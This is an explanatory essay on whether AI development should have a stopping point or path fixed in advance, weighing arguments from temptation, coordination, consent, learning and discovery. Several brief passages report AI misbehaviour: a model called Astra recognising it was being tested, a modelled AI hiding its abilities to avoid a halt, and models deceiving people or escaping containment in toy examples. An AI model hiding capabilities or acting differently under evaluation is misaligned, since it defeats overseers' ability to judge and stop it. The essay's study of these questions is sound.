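# Should AI development have a stopping point or path fixed in advance?

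## What it means to set a target for AI development

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop artificial intelligence (AI) as a series of models, each more capable than the one before, and mostly do not say where the series should end. A target for AI development is a decision, made before the models exist, about how far developers should go, how fast, or towards what goal.

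Two answers from November 2026 suggest how open the question remains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that anyone can build AI safely. Outsiders can hardly check that condition, because it depends on what the company believes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say they want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but they leave it to society to decide how far beyond human intelligence it should go.

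After the leadership crisis at OpenAI in late 2023, the magazine editor Nathan Gardels asked the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, in *When To Stop AI*, where the "capability ladder" should end. Schmidt saw the danger in AI that improves itself, acts autonomously and sets its own goals. He thought a government might one day ban work on such AI outside a national laboratory under military secrecy.

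### How AI models become more capable

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. It is a neural network, made up of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better on some task. A language model's first task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's intelligence comes mostly from this first stage of training, and that later techniques mainly harness it.

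Developers can measure how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token in a text of N tokens, its cross-entropy loss is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports some of the figures Pachocki released. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a log-perplexity (another name for L) of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set. GPT-4, which could usefully reason in written steps, had one of about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it describes as transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the scores, and expects more between 0.70 and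 0.68 without knowing what they will be. A developer can therefore choose a score at which to stop without knowing what a model with that score will be able to do.

AI progress has three main sources. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), put it at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ for the leading models of early 2025. Everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds without rest, would need around a billion years to match that. The second is better methods, which get more out of the same compute or let a finished model use tools and reason for longer. The third is AI itself, which now does part of the research. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to NDTV's *How AI Went From Hallucianating To Threatening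 Humanity*.

Developers disagree about how much this third source contributes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began the recent debate, Amodei (2026) names it as the main reason AI has advanced so much faster since the summer. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI credits its own steep gains in 2026 mainly to research and computing power and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Both accounts describe an early stage of recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. In the full version, people contribute little or nothing, and each generation can shorten the time to the next.

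"Human-level AI" usually means AI that does most jobs as well as skilled people. Aguirre objects that no such level exists, because people differ enormously in any skill and a machine may be far ahead of them in arithmetic but well behind in something else. He prefers a set of grades, from AI that matches a typical person across many tasks, through AI that matches experts, to "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which equals or beats top experts at essentially all intellectual tasks. The definition can also matter commercially. Leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI by how much money it could make.

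Superintelligence is a higher level of capability, at which AI far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. President Trump has started using the word for AI in general, a usage that Common Dreams, a progressive news site, distinguishes from the technical meaning. A limit on "superintelligence" in the president's sense would cover every chatbot now on sale.

### Four kinds of target

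A permanent ceiling is a level or kind of AI that developers must never build, with no stated way of lifting the limit. The central clause of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets such a ceiling. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent systems. A later Congress could repeal it, as it could any statute, but developers would not know from that what would have to change first. Aguirre's proposed caps on computing power also look like a ceiling, but he would let humanity go further once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

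A conditional stop is a limit that developers may pass only after meeting a stated requirement, called a relaxation condition. Under Pachocki's proposal, for example, developers would agree on a limit, expressed in perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. A working conditional stop needs a limit, a condition and somebody to judge whether developers have met the condition. OpenAI has so far given only an outline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman also want successive thresholds, each with its own safeguards. Developers who kept to them would advance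 in steps, with no set pace and no planned final step.

A trajectory target fixes the path of AI development instead of its end point. It may set a maximum rate of progress, or the order in which developers build different kinds of AI, such as reliable monitoring tools before more capable agents. For example, La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from building its own successor without human involvement.

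A statement of what AI is for gives development a purpose but sets the level of capability only indirectly, if at all. Aguirre's is fairly precise. He wants "Tool AI", which extends what people can do, stays under their control, and never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. Most such statements are looser. Altman and Brockman write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they treat this belief as the reason both to keep building and to set limits, so a developer could not use it alone to decide when to stop.

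### What a target is not

A target for AI development restricts what developers build next, while rules on use restrict what people do with existing models. Either can exist without the other. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped work on anything more powerful tomorrow, the public could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as before, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. A stop on new capabilities would therefore not remove the harms that critics see in surveillance, automated warfare or the monitoring of workers, if those are their main worry, because today's systems can already be used for these purposes.

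A pause of fixed length sets a period of time but no limit on capability. La Nación reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment (the work of making AI do what people want). The delay doesn't determine what Anthropic will do in February. OpenAI's pause in September was even looser. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it did safety and security work, then resumed. Rodriguez reports that outside testers could not tell whether the resulting model, Astra, was safe, because it often recognised that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If OpenAI had announced beforehand that it would resume only when testers could tell, the pause would have been a conditional stop. People often call conditional stops "pauses" too. The Sanders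 and Casar bill, for example, would "pause" advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist.

A target for AI development is also different from an AI system's goals, although people often use the two words interchangeably. A system's goals are whatever its behaviour is directed at. They may come from its training or a user's instructions, and Aguirre adds that a system can develop goals nobody gave it. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine told only to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. Alignment research tries to prevent such outcomes, but it does not determine how capable the next model should be. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. If so, success in alignment would not remove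 the case for a stopping point.

### Who sets the target

A single developer, an industry, a state or a group of states bound by a treaty could each adopt any of these targets, and an argument against one of them doing so often fails against another. For example, a company that stops alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, as Rodriguez explains, and the rivals may well build the same system anyway. This is a strong argument against one developer stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a limit that binds all developers. Lord Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

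An agreement within the industry addresses competition among the companies that sign it, but raises the question of who should write the rules. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but asks why the company that is winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, should help write its rules. Such an agreement also faces a legal difficulty, since Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

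States have authority that companies lack, but they also face the argument that slowing down would let a competitor win. The Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that hasty regulation would lose "the race to China". A treaty that included China would answer Johnson if each side could verify what the other was doing. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak worries about verification, and said on a panel reported by Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection has force against a government ban but not against a company's decision to halt its own work. Aguirre thinks the objection is weaker than it looks even for governments, because only a handful of firms make the specialised chips and governments could enforce a ban through them.

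### Four test cases

The rule "never build superintelligence" sets a permanent ceiling on AI capability. It allows any development below that ceiling, at any speed, and it works only if someone can tell when a model is about to exceed it.

"Not until scientists agree it is safe" is a conditional stop, as long as "it" refers to a definite level or kind of AI. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Hunt backs, also requires strong public support. The strictness of such a stop depends on its condition. If scientists could never agree, the limit would in effect be permanent.

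A rule that AI capability may grow no faster than a set rate is a trajectory target, and it doesn't rule out any level of capability. If developers start at capability C and may gain at most r units a year, they can still reach any higher level L after (L − C)/r years. The rule gives people more time, and its value depends on how they use it. It also requires a unit for measuring capability, which is part of the reason OpenAI is interested in perplexity.

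"Only tools for medicine" is harder to classify because its meaning depends on whom it addresses. If it is addressed to developers, it states what AI is for and would rule out general-purpose models, since a model that can read the whole medical literature can also do many other things. It would be a rule on use if it were addressed to hospitals or the public, and developers could still build whatever they liked.

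### Positions in late 2026

Sanders and Casar want a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until regulations exist. Hunt and the signatories of the 2025 statement want a prohibition that could be lifted with scientific consensus and public support, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called for a pause in frontier training. Altman, Brockman and Pachocki favour successive conditional stops that the whole industry would share. Amodei favours pacing, which slows progress without halting it. Hassabis has called that direction correct, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks small. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, considers AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and stays under human control, according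 to Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejects a "handover" of society to AI but has not said that Meta would slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants no preset end and advises others to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, although his administration has since encouraged the companies, through a voluntary accord, to admit outside evaluators.

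## Arguments for and against fixing the stopping point in advance

Sanders and Casar would write a stopping point into law now, while Amodei would wait for more evidence before deciding. The dispute is over when to decide, so two people could agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and still take different sides. People who want an early decision base their case on temptation, coordination and consent. Their opponents mostly argue that nobody yet knows enough to put the line in the right place.

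### Temptation

The argument from temptation concerns the judgement of whoever has to decide at the line.

1. When developers reach the line, the gains from going on will be immediate and most of the costs will come later.
2. The people in charge will then give those later costs too little weight.
3. A commitment made beforehand can hold them to the better decision.

If all three premises are true, the time to decide is before anyone gets there.

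Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when the planner will want to abandon it later although nothing unexpected has happened. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) says he would pay extra to have the television in his hotel room disconnected, because he knows he will want to watch the late film and would now prefer not to watch it. An ordinary change of mood doesn't create this conflict. Someone with no appetite after breakfast can still order a sensible dinner, because they are happy for their evening preferences to prevail.

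Suppose that going past the stopping point brings an immediate benefit of 10 and a later harm of 15, and that people count anything in the future at half its value. Years beforehand, both are in the future, so people count the benefit as 5 and the harm as 7.5, and they prefer to stop. When they reach the stopping point, the benefit is immediate and counts as 10, while the harm still counts as 7.5, so they prefer to continue even though they have learned nothing new.

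More generally, call the gain g, the cost c and the weight on the future β, a number between 0 and 1. Someone deciding far ahead will choose to stop if g is less than c, but on reaching the line will choose to go on if g is more than βc. They will therefore reverse their decision whenever g lies between βc and c. In the example, this happens for any β below two thirds. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) traces this research back to Robert Strotz in 1956.

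In the example, an early decision to stop survives only if breaking it brings an immediate penalty above 2.5. A fine that arrives after years of litigation also counts half, so it would have to exceed 5. A commitment must also be visible and hard to undo, as Schelling (1956) shows in *An Essay on Bargaining* with a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. If the bet is enforceable and the seller knows about it, the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet fails as a commitment if the seller can find the third party and buy the buyer's release. A pledge of reputation can replace the bet, but only if the public can see both the promise and the outcome.

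Amodei's condition for stopping does badly by this standard because it depends on what Anthropic believes. A statutory fine does better, unless the government wants the next model as much as the company does and waives the fine.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, reached a similar conclusion about governments without assuming any weakness of will. A government may prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but still protect any houses that are built there. People foresee this, build the houses and get dams and levees. The government does the best thing available at every step and still ends up with an outcome it never wanted, which a law against building would have prevented. Inflation can work the same way. In their model, a government can reduce unemployment only by producing more inflation than people expect. People come to expect the higher inflation,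 so it no longer reduces unemployment.

Data centres could create the same problem as the houses. If investors expect a government to relax its limit on AI once they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computers for larger models, they will spend the money, and relaxing the limit may then be the best choice left. A limit that investors believed in would prevent the spending. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness does not cause the problem, so this version of the argument doesn't need premise 2. It relies even more on premise 3, because a limit won't prevent the spending if investors expect it to collapse.

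The evidence on how likely AI developers are to misjudge the consequences of stopping or continuing is mostly indirect. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, writes that a developer at the stopping point must choose between a certain loss from stopping and an uncertain catastrophe from continuing, and expects the pressure to distort the developer's beliefs. This is a prediction, although a plausible one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a threshold set in advance removes some of that freedom. They add that it gives companies a stronger reason to report a low risk. Fixing the stopping point in advance therefore shifts the temptation from excusing a risk to underreporting it, and helps much more if someone other than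 the developer measures the risk.

A developer may also neglect a harm because other people will bear it, and this problem needs a different remedy. A company that gains 10 from continuing and bears only half of a harm of 15 will want to continue at every date. It therefore has no earlier, wiser preference to protect and no reason to bind itself, and a voluntary promise to stop would be unreliable. Society, which bears the whole harm, would have to impose the limit.

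Opponents reply that people who change their minds on reaching the stopping point may be right to do so. They will know more then than they do now, and the earlier self is not always wiser. Schelling admits to a bias here because he writes only when he is awake, so his writing leaves out the self that might prefer to stay in bed. Similarly, a person who argues today for a strict limit has not yet seen what the next model could do.

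AI already has something like a test case, but it supports both readings. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule that somebody might have written in 2020, under which developers would pause if AI appeared to deceive people, broke out of containment in a toy example or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done, or nearly done, all of these things, and companies have carried on developing them. Believers in temptation think this shows people growing used to what would once have alarmed them, while sceptics think the 2020 line would have been too low, since models with these traits turned out to be usable. Nobody wrote that rule at the time, and anyone who reconstructs it now knows which lines AI has crossed. A real line would at least have obliged the companies to explain at the time why it was wrong, and their explanations would help settle whether premise 2,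 on which the dispute depends, is true.

### Coordination

An early line may be useful even if everyone's judgement stays perfectly sound.

1. Most developers and states will stop only if their rivals do.
2. Rivals can prepare for a stop, check it and match it only if they know where it lies.
3. They need to start preparing well before the danger is obvious.

Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation give some support to premise 2. Players pay into a common fund, and all lose heavily if the total falls short of a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of a known threshold made successful cooperation virtually certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had little effect, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay restored the usual incentive to let others pay.

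For example, suppose ten players can each pay 10, and a catastrophe will cost each of them 30 if the total falls short of 100. If the other nine have paid, the tenth would save 10 by holding back but lose 30, so the tenth player pays. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, holding back raises the chance of catastrophe by only 10 percentage points. The player then saves 10 and loses an average of 3. Every player can make the same calculation, and if they all hold back, catastrophe is certain.

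The working paper *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds of where it lay. Early signals that players were willing to contribute their share helped. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold.

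These results apply only partly to AI. The threshold in the experiments is the point where disaster strikes, whereas people choose a stopping point. Once one is named, everyone knows where to stop but not where the danger begins, so a developer that doubts a small step over the line would hurt anyone still has a reason to take it. A treaty could partly solve this problem by attaching a sanction to the agreed line. The sanction would deter developers as the catastrophe deters participants in the experiments, since everyone would know exactly where it applied.

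Agreement may also be easier to reach early. Holden Karnofsky argues this in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on promises of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with development delayed if necessary. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who expect such a model soon will support the commitment because they expect it to bring protections soon, and people who think the model will never exist can support it because it would require little more of them than some testing. Once the model arrives, the second group would have to accept the protections and any delay, and may refuse to sign. Karnofsky adds that a commitment helps companies plan, since a company that expects the capability in a certain number of years knows what security and safeguards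 it must have built by then.

*An 'AGI Emergency Eject Criteria' consensus could be really useful* applies this thinking to a complete halt. It proposes that AI researchers agree, by a majority of at least 70%, on which properties of an AI system would lead them all to support stopping development. Researchers could then try to build harmless toy systems with those properties, which might reveal the danger before a lethal system existed. Governments, whose help a shutdown would require, would know what to look for and already have the experts' agreement. One commenter likes the idea but worries that everyone would keep developing AI without pause until it met the criteria.

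There is a serious worry that naming a stopping point encourages developers to race towards it, but this is more of a problem if the point is a date than if it is a level of capability. With a date, developers who work faster reach a higher capability before they stop. A commenter on *Pausing AI ASAP is preferable to agreeing to pause at some…* expects that companies told of a future pause would borrow heavily, expand their staff and computing power, and push capabilities as far as they could in the time left. Racing towards a set level of capability only makes the stop come sooner, though this still does harm because everyone else has less time to prepare.

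Another commenter on that post points out that no company can halt all its training runs instantly, so even an immediate pause needs a date. If companies promise only to stop "as soon as possible", each can delay without anyone being able to prove bad faith, which a two-week deadline would prevent. The commenter also suggests that companies could settle on a date without a treaty. Anthropic could announce that it would pause by the end of a given month if OpenAI committed to the same date, which would give everyone an obvious point to converge on. But Schelling warns that if each side publicly commits to a different line before hearing from the other, neither can move, and the result is stalemate.

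A more sceptical reply denies premise 3, on the grounds that governments can perhaps wait for clear evidence of danger and then act quickly. Katja Grace disagrees in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, because nobody can stop at the moment they decide to, and development will continue while they work out how. One commenter there says that policymakers and the public would first have to be persuaded, and experts would have to design a way of tracking chips. The commenter adds that a first round of negotiations would probably fail, and that the eventual agreement would take effect two years later. Others reply that the US government could order the main American companies to stop and settle the details afterwards.

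Events in 2026 gave each side some evidence. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic had to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos. The US can evidently interrupt the use of a model quickly, but the controls did not halt training or bind any other country. Premise 3 is therefore doubtful for an emergency halt within the US and much stronger for an international stop that other governments must verify. The case for fixing a stopping point early depends on which kind of stop the danger would require.

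### Consent

The argument from consent would apply even to a developer with perfect judgement and no rivals.

1. Developers of frontier models expose everyone to some risk of catastrophe, including people who have no say in the matter.
2. Anyone who imposes such a risk owes the people exposed to it an account of what they are trying to build, why, and what would make them stop.
3. They cannot give that account without naming a stopping point.

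The AI researcher Peter Barnett made a modest version of this demand in 2023, without asking for a cap on capability. Leading companies were saying that misaligned AI might cause human extinction and that they intended to build AI as capable as people. Barnett asked them to say openly that the attempt was dangerous and to name the circumstances that still made it reasonable, such as the belief that a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first. He also asked them to list specific observations, verifiable by others, that would lead them to consider stopping. He wanted the companies' reasons to be public so that everyone could notice if those reasons no longer held.

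Some critics worry that a company that publishes a 10% chance of catastrophe may lose customers to a competitor that publishes nothing, and may attract regulators. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given such odds in interviews without driving the company's customers away. An official statement could do more damage than a chief executive's remark, but companies could avoid the problem by publishing their estimates together.

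A stronger reply is to accept premises 1 and 2 and reject premise 3. A developer could honestly announce that it has no stopping point and will judge each model on the evidence. Some AI researchers would probably say this. A commenter on *An 'AGI Emergency Eject Criteria' consensus could be really useful* expects many of them to answer that no property of an AI would make them support a halt, and thinks the public deserves to hear it. The announcement would fully describe where development leads, because the developer intends to go wherever the evidence allows.

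Whether that is enough depends on what an account is for. A developer can keep people informed without setting a stopping point, but people who are supposed to accept or refuse the risk need to know its limits. Patients who agree to exploratory surgery do not know what the surgeon will find, but their consent still limits what the surgeon may do. If a developer promises only to use good judgement, the public has to trust the developer and has no particular risk to accept.

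Even if a company set a precise stopping point, the public would not have consented to it if the company decided alone, because people could read it but not reject it. The argument from consent therefore supports a decision by legislatures or voters more than a declaration by a company. It also makes permanent ceilings harder to defend, because they bind people not yet born, who will know more about AI than anyone does now and may resent losing its benefits. A conditional stop is easier to defend because it leaves later generations a known way to reopen the question.

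### Learning

Developers learn much of what they know about a new model by building and testing it. The unpredicted abilities that Pachocki describes are a good reason to distrust a stopping point set years ahead. Fixing it today means guessing which models will be harmful instead of waiting to test them. This argument depends on tests revealing a good deal about the danger before the harm occurs, and on people acting on the results.

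Suppose the next step is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 30. Taking it without testing is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 30, or −10 on average, so a fixed stop, worth 0, is better. But suppose developers have a test that never raises a false alarm but misses a share m of the harmful cases. If they go on only after a clean result, they can expect ½ × 10 − ½ × m × 30, or 5 − 15m, which is better than the fixed stop if m is below one third. For example, a test that misses a quarter of the harmful cases gives an average gain of 1.25.

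A larger possible loss requires a more accurate test. If a model is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the share of harmful models the test misses must stay below the gain divided by the loss. If the loss is 3,000 instead of 30, the test may miss no more than one harmful model in 300. By a common statistical rule of thumb, testers would have to run the test on about 900 harmful models, and catch every one, to be 95% confident of such a rate. They do not have 900 dangerous superintelligences to test. False alarms lower the limit further. In the original example, where the loss is 30, a test that also rejects one in five harmless models may miss only about 27% of the harmful ones.

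The Carnegie Endowment describes several ways in which current capability tests can mislead. A model may fail a test and then succeed with a different prompt, further training or better tools. It may pass because it memorised similar problems. Nobody can run the most informative experiment on weapons, in which novices would try to make and release one with a model's help, so testers rely on easier tasks and leave a margin for error. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a halt that depends on a capability test and finds that even an AI that shares human aims will hide its abilities if it values continuing and can hide them easily enough.

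Developers usually have to train a model before they can test it, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that they must stop before a dangerous system exists. Because nobody knows where the danger begins, it proposes setting a conservative limit rather than waiting to learn more. This follows only if overshooting would do far more harm than stopping short, and some opponents of a stop believe the forgone benefits would be of similar size.

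The learning argument also requires that someone be able to stop after a bad result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that knowing a system is unsafe is of little use if no one can halt its development or release. It also points out that people learn less when progress is faster. If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. People who want to wait until the line to decide whether to stop therefore need many of the same controls on AI development that advocates of an early line want to put in place.

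A developer can learn from tests and still be tempted to go ahead too soon. If the loss of 30 comes later, a developer who counts later losses at half their value will value testing first at 5 − 7.5m, which is positive as long as the test misses fewer than two thirds of the harmful cases. That developer would accept a test that misses half of them, although someone who weighed the loss in full would reject it. Better tests help, but the person deciding at the stopping point may accept tests that are not good enough.

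Amador and colleagues study this conflict in people who save for the future. Leaving a saver free to choose lets her respond when she later learns how urgently she needs money, but it also lets her give in to the temptation to spend too much. If an outsider can verify her need, a contract can release the money only when the need is real, and temptation no longer matters. If she alone knows her need, she has to give up some freedom or accept some overspending.

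In the simplest version of the model, her need is either low or high. The best rule ignores her information entirely whenever β, the weight she gives the future, is no greater than the low need divided by the high one. If β is one half, for example, she should have no discretion unless the high need is more than twice the low. When her need can take many values, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving that applies whatever need she claims, because at the very top of the range she would overspend regardless of what she had learned.

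Amador and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could justify spending caps for governments, and it may also apply to AI. A developer could keep its discretion over modest steps but face a fixed limit on the most extreme ones, where temptation is likely to be greatest. If independent testers could verify that a model was safe, a stop could depend on their findings, and developers would not have to choose between committing in advance and responding to what they learn.

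A rule fixed in advance can still respond to events. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator that must set one rule for dividing computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, without knowing how productive safety research will be. The division can depend on the date and the state of development. The paper looks for the minimum productivity the regulator must be sure of to guarantee that risk stays within a limit. It gives a lower bound on this minimum that no rule can beat, and an upper bound from a simple rule that works. The regulator therefore needs assurance that safety research will reach some minimum productivity, but doesn't need to know exactly how productive it will be.

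The case for waiting to learn more before fixing a stopping point therefore depends mainly on whether tests will reveal the danger in time and whether someone other than the developer can check them. If both are true, a permanent limit set now would ignore useful evidence from later tests, but otherwise waiting gives the developer more discretion with little reliable evidence to guide it.

### Discovery has no knowable end

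Some opponents object to any preset endpoint, however good the tests are. They argue that nobody can foresee where research will lead, so an endpoint chosen in advance can only obstruct it. This argument has a respectable history in the philosophy of science.

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no society can predict its own future knowledge, since it would then already have that knowledge. He distrusted "utopian" engineering, which remakes society according to a blueprint, and a final destination for AI resembles such a blueprint. He preferred "piecemeal" engineering, which makes small changes, compares the results with expectations and corrects the mistakes, much like testing one AI model at a time.

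The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares scientists to helpers assembling a jigsaw puzzle. They get almost nowhere if each works alone on a share of the pieces, but if they work in sight of one another, each can add the next piece as soon as someone else's makes it possible. Because nobody knows the finished picture, they can advance only step by step, and a central authority would reduce the group to the ability of the one person directing it. Polanyi calls the aim of guiding science towards public benefit impossible and even nonsensical.

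Polanyi recalls a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell had to name a technical use for the theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, and a few months later the first atomic bomb exploded. The story supports his claim that scientists cannot foresee where their work will lead. It is less reassuring as an argument against limits, because the use they failed to foresee was a weapon.

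The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that an ambitious objective misleads a search, because the steps towards a great discovery rarely look like the discovery itself. In one of their earlier experiments, a program evolved simulated robots to find their way through a maze. When the program favoured robots that finished nearest the exit, the robots kept running into dead ends close to it, and only 3 of 40 attempts on a hard maze succeeded. When it favoured robots that did something new, 39 of 40 attempts succeeded.

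The maze experiment is evidence against choosing a goal and rewarding whatever seems nearest to it, as a government might if it directed all AI research towards a cure for cancer. It is much weaker evidence against a stopping point, which excludes one region and leaves researchers free to explore the rest. Lehman and Stanley tested a version of their method that discarded any candidate failing a minimum requirement, and the search could still proceed without an objective. A ban on superintelligence would similarly rule out some research without setting a goal for the rest, though any benefits of the excluded research would be lost.

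Popper's views also pose problems for opponents of a stop. He recommended small steps because people can correct small mistakes, and he thought governments should fight definite evils before pursuing ideal ends. A prohibition on one dangerous kind of AI fits that advice reasonably well. His method gives no reason to take a step that could be irreversible merely to see what happens.

Polanyi's argument depends on scientists choosing their own problems and seeing one another's results. Companies that build frontier models direct large teams, keep many of their methods secret and decide which results to publish, so researchers cannot see all of one another's work. Even for ordinary science, Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on research seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

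The discovery argument depends on the premise that setting an end to development means directing research. That is true of a detailed path or a compulsory purpose, but mostly false of a ceiling on capability. The argument is therefore a better objection to "build only tools for medicine" than to "never build superintelligence", although an official who has to decide which experiments approach superintelligence will also direct some research.

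### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem in governing new technologies. Early on, people can change a technology cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

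Advocates of an early stop emphasise the second half of the dilemma, the risk of acting too late. Miotti agrees with Aguirre in Persuasion that governments could enforce a ban today through the few suppliers of advanced chips, but warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware might make monitoring impossible within years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors who began by watching clusters of 100,000 chips would have to watch clusters as small as about 400 after five years. Grace argues that anyone who waits until they are confident that current models are dangerous will have started very late.

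Opponents argue that a line fixed early has to use something people can already measure, which may have little to do with the harm. Training compute is easy to count, for example, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think it is too imperfect a measure of risk to decide by itself whether a project may go ahead. An early stop that seems unnecessary in hindsight could also make the public less willing to accept a later one. Grace expects the reverse, because governments that have stopped development once will know how to do it again. A commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* says that scientists learned a great deal from Covid, but public support for strict measures may well be weaker now than before the pandemic. Neither side has much evidence about how an AI pause would compare with Covid.

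The dilemma is that early decisions are ill-informed and late ones difficult, which alone favours neither side. The choice depends on which error people could undo more easily. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which seems to favour an early limit. A government can lift a ban in a day, but it cannot recall a model whose weights have spread across the world, or return an economy to its state before it came to depend on the model.

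Limits can become entrenched too. In the comments on Grace's essay, one opponent of a pause predicts that supporters of a pause would first ask to inspect the laboratories, then to halt development, and finally to make the halt permanent. An agency set up to enforce a limit might resist losing its purpose, and people who never saw the benefits of more advanced AI would not campaign for them. These are reasons to doubt that a mistaken stop is easier to reverse than a mistaken advance. That premise is most plausible for a stop whose terms specify from the beginning what would end it and who would decide, and least plausible for a permanent ceiling.

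## Human cloning and other technologies that were held back

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal, and many commentators expected a human clone within a few years. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has credibly reported one. Advocates of a limit on AI, including Aguirre, cite this as a precedent. They argue that societies agreed not to clone people even though cloning seemed feasible and some people wanted it. They also argue that AI beyond a certain line is similar in the ways that matter. If both claims are true, stopping AI development is possible and less extreme than it sounds.

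Almost all governments condemned cloning people, but the United Nations (UN) never produced a treaty against it and the US Congress never banned it. Something besides law must have held people back, and the value of the precedent depends on whether the same thing would hold back AI developers.

### The response to Dolly

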